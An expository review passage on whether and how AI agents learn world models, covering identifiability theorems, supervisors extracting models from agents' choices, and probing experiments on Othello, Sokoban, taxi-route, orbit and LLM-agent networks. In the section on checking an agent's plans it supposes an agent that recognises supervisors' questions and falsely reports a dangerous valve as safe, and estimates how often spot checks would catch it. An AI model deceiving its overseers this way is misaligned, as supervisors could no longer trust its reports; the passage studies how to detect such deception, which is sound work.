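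Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A helps 80% of the new patients and B helps 20%, so an AI with that model would choose A. In the other, A helps 40% and B helps 80%, so an AI with that model would choose B.

The observer could predict the choice if the new conditions had been more common before. Suppose 80% of the original patients had been in the range, with the same results in that range. Treatment A would then help at least 80% of the new patients and B at most 60%, so the AI would have to choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind for interventions that fix variables. If the condition fails for a decision, some model that fits the data makes that decision the best one. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible beliefs. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure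 has changed but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

The range widens if the observer assumes less. In the original example, the AI's estimate of A's advantage over B could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If its beliefs about the familiar environment can also be wrong by up to 0.1, in a standard measure of distance between distributions, the range becomes roughly −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI could be pursuing an aim unrelated to the patients' health, every value from −1 to 1 is possible.

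The same approach shows how little the observer can learn from behaviour about some moral judgements. She can partly narrow down what the AI believes about harm. On the original figures, A fails only among the 60% of patients outside the range, and B helps a third of those, so the AI could believe that anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients would be helped by B but not by A. But she can never establish from its behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair, if a fair decision is one that would have had the same result for someone from a different group.

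These limits are consistent with the theorem about domain shifts, under which recovering a causal model requires seeing an agent's choices after a very wide range of interventions. An observer who has watched the agent in only one environment has seen none of those choices.

### Using an extracted model to check an agent's plans

Several proposals for AI safety depend on an accurate model of the environment, but agents may come to act competently in environments that people can't model themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest that supervisors extract a model from an agent's choices and check the agent's plans against it. This would be most useful in those environments.

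Supervisors who want to use the model to learn about the environment need an agent that is competent in the real environment, but it makes no difference whether the agent stores or consults the model. If the answers in a lookup table imply that a valve sticks 35% of the time, and this is true, supervisors can use the number. If they want to predict the agent's behaviour instead, they need to know its goal and the model it acts on, including any mistakes in that model.

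The number of questions is manageable only in small environments. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 probabilities. At about five goals for each, the supervisors would ask 10,000 questions, which a program could answer quickly because it only has to name its first action. In the building with twenty doors, which has about a million states and one action per door, there are about 22 trillion probabilities. At a thousand questions a second, the supervisors would need about 3,500 years. 100 questions might be enough, but only if the supervisors already knew that the doors worked independently.

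Estimating the probability of a rare event requires much longer goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not have to learn some improbable transitions if it is imperfect or its goals have limited depth. With 20 uses of a valve in the goal, an optimal agent bets on no bursts whenever the probability of a burst is below about 3.4%, so it gives the same answers for a valve that bursts once in a thousand uses as for one that never bursts. To tell these valves apart, the supervisors would need goals with about 700 uses and an agent that was competent at them.

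The supervisors also have to list the environment's states correctly. Suppose the agent has noticed that a latch sticks in damp weather, but their list includes only whether the door is open or shut. The chance that a push works then depends on the weather, which isn't on the list, so the theorem no longer applies. Supervisors are most likely to leave something out where the agent knows more than they do, which is also where they would most like to have its model.

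Finally, the agent has to try to achieve the goals it gets. An agent that recognised the questions could answer as if a dangerous valve were safe, and its answers could be as consistent as honest ones. Supervisors could check for this by measuring some of the probabilities themselves. If they checked 300 of the 2,000, chosen at random, they would have about a 96% chance of catching an agent that had falsified 20 of them, but only a 15% chance if it had falsified one.

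## What experiments on trained networks show

The theorems don't settle whether an agent stores or uses a model, so researchers have looked for models inside particular networks. The most informative cases are networks that weren't trained to build a model, unlike the simulated agents in the papers on long goals and on single transitions. Some of these networks seem to have acquired part of a model anyway. Others do extremely well under familiar conditions but then make mistakes that an accurate model would have prevented.

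### Reading the activity, changing it and changing the task

Suppose a robot's network contains 100 numbers that change as it works. A researcher records these numbers many times, along with whether the door is open. She then looks for a weighted sum of the numbers, called a linear probe, that is high when the door is open and low when it is shut. If the probe also works on new recordings, the network's activity contains the state of the door in an accessible form. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can find information in more complicated forms, but it may compute part of the answer itself. Researchers therefore try the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input for comparison.

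A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. Researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. In their paper on the meaning of "world model", Li and colleagues describe a text-generating network in which one unit tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone. The network continued texts negatively when researchers held the unit at zero and positively when they held it at one. Li and colleagues call such a representation a causal world model. Here "causal" means that the representation affects the network's output, not that it represents causal relations in the world, such as a latch driving a lamp.

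Researchers can also change the network's task or environment without changing the network, for example by blocking a corridor. If the robot still succeeds, what it has learned covers the new situation, although the test doesn't show what form that knowledge takes. If it fails, its knowledge was too limited or it didn't use what it knew, even if a probe had worked well.

### A network that tracks an Othello board

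In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network to continue lists of moves. The network received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate which squares were neighbours or that there was a board.

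After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was empty, black or white. The lowest error rates in any layer were as follows.

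| Type of probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An error rate of 1.7% is about one wrong square per board. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So the network used its representation of the board to predict legal moves, even for boards that could not have appeared in its training data.

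### Later work on Othello

The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Suppose the activity for a square is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so a linear probe for "black" finds no consistent signal. A linear probe for "mine" works well, so a failed probe doesn't show that information is absent. The paper also controlled the network's predictions by adding simple vectors to its activity.

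*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board state even from a network with a single layer. One layer has little capacity to reconstruct a game move by move, so much of the board may be recoverable from fairly simple clues in the move list.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that probing each square separately can't measure how well the squares fit together into a board. The study trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Using a different method, it reports what it considers more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

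Even a perfect representation of the board describes only its current state. The legal moves depend on where the discs are now, so the network can predict them without working out how the board would look after each one. A researcher could add a possible move to the list and use the probe to read the resulting board, so the network and probe together could predict the effect of a move. But the experiments don't show that the network makes such predictions before it produces a move. Training on random games did little to encourage this, since it rewarded only the prediction of legal moves.

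### A model-free agent that plans

Experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban found something closer to a predictor. The player has to push each box through a small maze onto a target but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through 250 million steps of model-free training. The agent's network has three layers, each with a grid of activity that matches the eight-by-eight board, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

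Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers in one layer's activity at that square, but predicted these directions far better than probes given the visible board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

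To test whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested it on 200 levels with a choice of paths for the agent and 200 with a choice of paths for a box.

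| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe's vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes also detected a new route in the agent's activity after the intervention. So the vectors seem to have changed the agent's plan as well as its next move.

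The agent also solved more levels when Bush and colleagues made it stand still for its first five steps, which allowed 15 extra rounds of computation. Nothing on the board moved during those steps, so the agent received no new information, but the routes that the probes found became better predictions of what it would do. Across versions of the agent saved during training, those with more accurate probes also gained more from the extra time. This is hard to explain if the agent simply had a stored response to each board.

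Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is guided by the result, even if it has no explicit model. The evidence that the agent forms plans and follows them is strong, but the evidence that it evaluates them is mainly examples, such as one where it replaced a route that looked attractive but was impossible with a longer one.

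The probes also found less than a full world model. They showed where the boxes will go if the agent follows its current plan, but not what would result from every push it could make. The network must use some information about how pushes move boxes to replace an impossible route, but the experiments don't isolate that information. The match between the network's grid and the board may also have made this kind of planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in another game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

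### Taxi routes without a coherent map

A network can do well on its training task without a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that correct next moves are weak evidence of such a model. Their example is a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random keeps no track of the game, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

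Researchers trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another learned from random walks through the streets.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' predictions fitted a single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections and a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should accept it only after that route. They also tested the networks with detours, replacing a network's choice with a random valid turn that still left a valid way to the destination.

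| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is valid | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to the same place | 10% | 50% |
| Continuations that distinguish two places, correctly recognised | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
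| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes was very fragile. Without detours, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, but a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced its success rate by 30 percentage points. If a typical route had 40 turns, only about a third of routes would have included a detour, so a single detour would usually have been enough to make the network fail.

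Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, this map contained streets with impossible directions and others that would need flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, they got a map much closer to the real one.

This network may have handled detours well despite its poor map partly because, when it drove, it took only the turn it rated most likely. The tests of continuations counted every turn to which it gave a probability of at least 1%, so a network can fail them because of unlikely turns that it would never take.

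Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two Othello networks. The one trained on random games played almost perfectly whatever detours the researchers introduced, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. In both cases, the network with more varied experience had learned more of the underlying structure. The researchers also gave language models seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time.

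### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Astronomers could use Kepler's ellipses to predict planetary orbits accurately before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also comes to rely on Newton's laws. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

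Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network learned new tasks. If it organises its inputs according to the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it should need only a few examples of a task that depends on these to generalise correctly. They trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. It predicted the rest poorly.

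The researchers also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. On five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One, the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, did not include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

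This method also helped explain what the Othello networks had learned. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often misplaced discs but left the legal moves unchanged. Networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. They seem to have kept mainly what their training task depended on, like the parcel robot with its wrong probabilities for the lift. Vafa and colleagues also cite a study of the computations inside an Othello network, which found a collection of rules of thumb instead of one coherent model.

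Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from its training data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear fit from the network's codes for these symbols to the coordinate explained only 86% of the variation. They argue that a network with such a distorted map of space can't calculate distances well enough to find the law of gravity.

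In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that halving the number of intervals cut the unexplained variation by about 60%, and doubling the amount of data cut it by about 55%. They also gave networks exact coordinates instead of symbols, and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers limited a network's input to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of forces instead.

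So networks of this type can learn Newtonian mechanics, and the original network failed partly because of its design. But that network somehow predicted positions very accurately despite its poor map, so the map doesn't fully explain the failure. Liu and colleagues also had to build in part of the answer, namely that the next position depends only on the recent past, as Newton's laws imply.

Their results support the more general point that accurate prediction doesn't determine which model a network learns. A network can predict the rest of a planet's orbit by fitting an ellipse or by calculating forces. If a comet struck the planet, the old ellipse would no longer apply, but the planet's new path could still be calculated from the law of gravity.

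### Can an intervention test fail?

A probe can find information in a network that researchers can't use to control it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes worked in two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activity along one direction had an effect of 33 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but the same kind of intervention in BAGEL had an effect of −7 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. More complicated changes in BAGEL didn't produce the intended effect either.

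When an intervention fails, the network may not use the information, or the researchers may have changed the wrong thing. If they can always choose the second explanation, the test is circular.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how this problem arises for causal models in general. Suppose a door's latch is free 35% of the time, and someone claims that the latch controls the lamp beside it. If the claim is true, wiring the lamp to stay green should leave the latch free 35% of the time. If the latch is instead free 83% of the time after an electrician does this, the claim's defender can reply that the electrician must have disturbed the latch too. But if the test of whether the electrician changed only the lamp is that the latch stays at 35%, no result could refute the claim.

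Jørgensen and colleagues prove that on this reading, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every intervention test. They also prove that any rule for matching real actions to interventions is circular if it satisfies four conditions that each seem desirable. They examine five rules that avoid circularity by dropping at least one of these conditions. They suggest that in practice scientists often rely on unstated restrictions, such as experimental protocols, to settle what counts as a given intervention.

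Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss the Othello or Sokoban experiments, but the same objection could apply to them. In the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues used the probe to decide when they had changed the represented board, but the probe did not determine which moves the network then predicted, so the experiment could have failed. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues judged success by the agent's route and compared their vectors with random ones of similar size. The failure in BAGEL also shows that researchers don't explain away every negative result.

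Further controls can make such tests more convincing. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies networks explicitly trained as world models. In its test, a single change to the network's activity must set off the intended sequence of predictions, and the result must differ from what happens with no change, a random change or a change towards the wrong target. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a two-way test for a navigating agent. Researchers keep the part of the activity they think matters and scramble the rest, then do the reverse. If they have found the right part, the agent should navigate well only in the first case.

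### Language-model agents that receive a causal model

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose actions, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Engineers can give the agent a world model as separate software. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested whether doing so improves the agent's decisions.

The Causal Compose system records what happens after actions in different parts of the environment, such as payment and delivery, and uses these records to build a graph of which parts affect which others. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks whether the necessary earlier steps are complete and predicts the consequences. If the action fails these checks, the system has the agent revise it. After the agent acts, the system compares its prediction with what happened.

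Song and Cai compared this system with an agent with no separate world model, one with a model of which events tend to follow which, and one given the true causal graph. They used household tasks described in text and customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The success rates were as follows.

| What the agent received | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate world model | 42% | 38% | 18% |
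| Model of observed sequences | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal graph | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| Causal Compose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

The model of observed sequences made the agent worse at two of the three kinds of task. In a separate simulation, Song and Cai strengthened a hidden cause of both the agent's recorded actions and their outcomes. The average squared error of this kind of model rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.04. This is the same problem as in the clinic, where severity influenced both treatment and recovery.

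To get the best results, the agent had to use the true graph well, not just have it. In another test on customer-service tasks, an agent with the true graph succeeded 45% of the time, and 75% of the time when Song and Cai also highlighted its current goal.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Song and Cai report no confidence intervals for the main results and warn against treating the results as precise rankings. There were 134 household tasks, so chance would often move a single run's success rate by about four percentage points.

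In these experiments, the agent receives a world model from outside. The results suggest that the language model wasn't already making full use of equivalent information, but they don't show whether its own network contained that information. The network might contain the rule that a refund requires a cancelled order, and the agent might still fail to check whether the order was cancelled.

### How competent these networks were

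None of the failures contradicts the necessity theorems, because none of the networks had the competence the theorems assume. The orbit network took no actions, and Vafa and colleagues didn't ask it to make decisions after an intervention, such as a change in the sun's mass. It learned from a record of undisturbed orbits, and no theorem implies that predicting such a record accurately requires a causal model. The Othello networks also learned only to continue records and had no goals.

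The taxi networks are closer to goal-conditioned agents, since each received a destination and had to find a route to it. But the network trained on shortest routes succeeded only 8% of the time when each turn had a 10% chance of a detour. A perfect driver would always have succeeded, so the network's relative regret was 0.92. The network lacked a coherent map, and it could not reliably reach its destination from wherever a detour left it.

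The network trained on random routes is a harder case. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random turns replaced half of its choices, yet its implied map made little sense. However, it needed only one usable turn at each point to complete a route, not a full list of streets, and the route could be roundabout as long as it stayed below 100 directions. Richens and colleagues recover a model from goals that limit the agent's attempts much more tightly, and Vafa and colleagues didn't test the network on such goals.

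The Sokoban agent learned to represent the future paths of its boxes. No theorem implies that it had to, because it had only one kind of task and the rules never changed. But looking ahead was still useful, because there were far too many possible puzzles to memorise and the agent couldn't undo a bad push.
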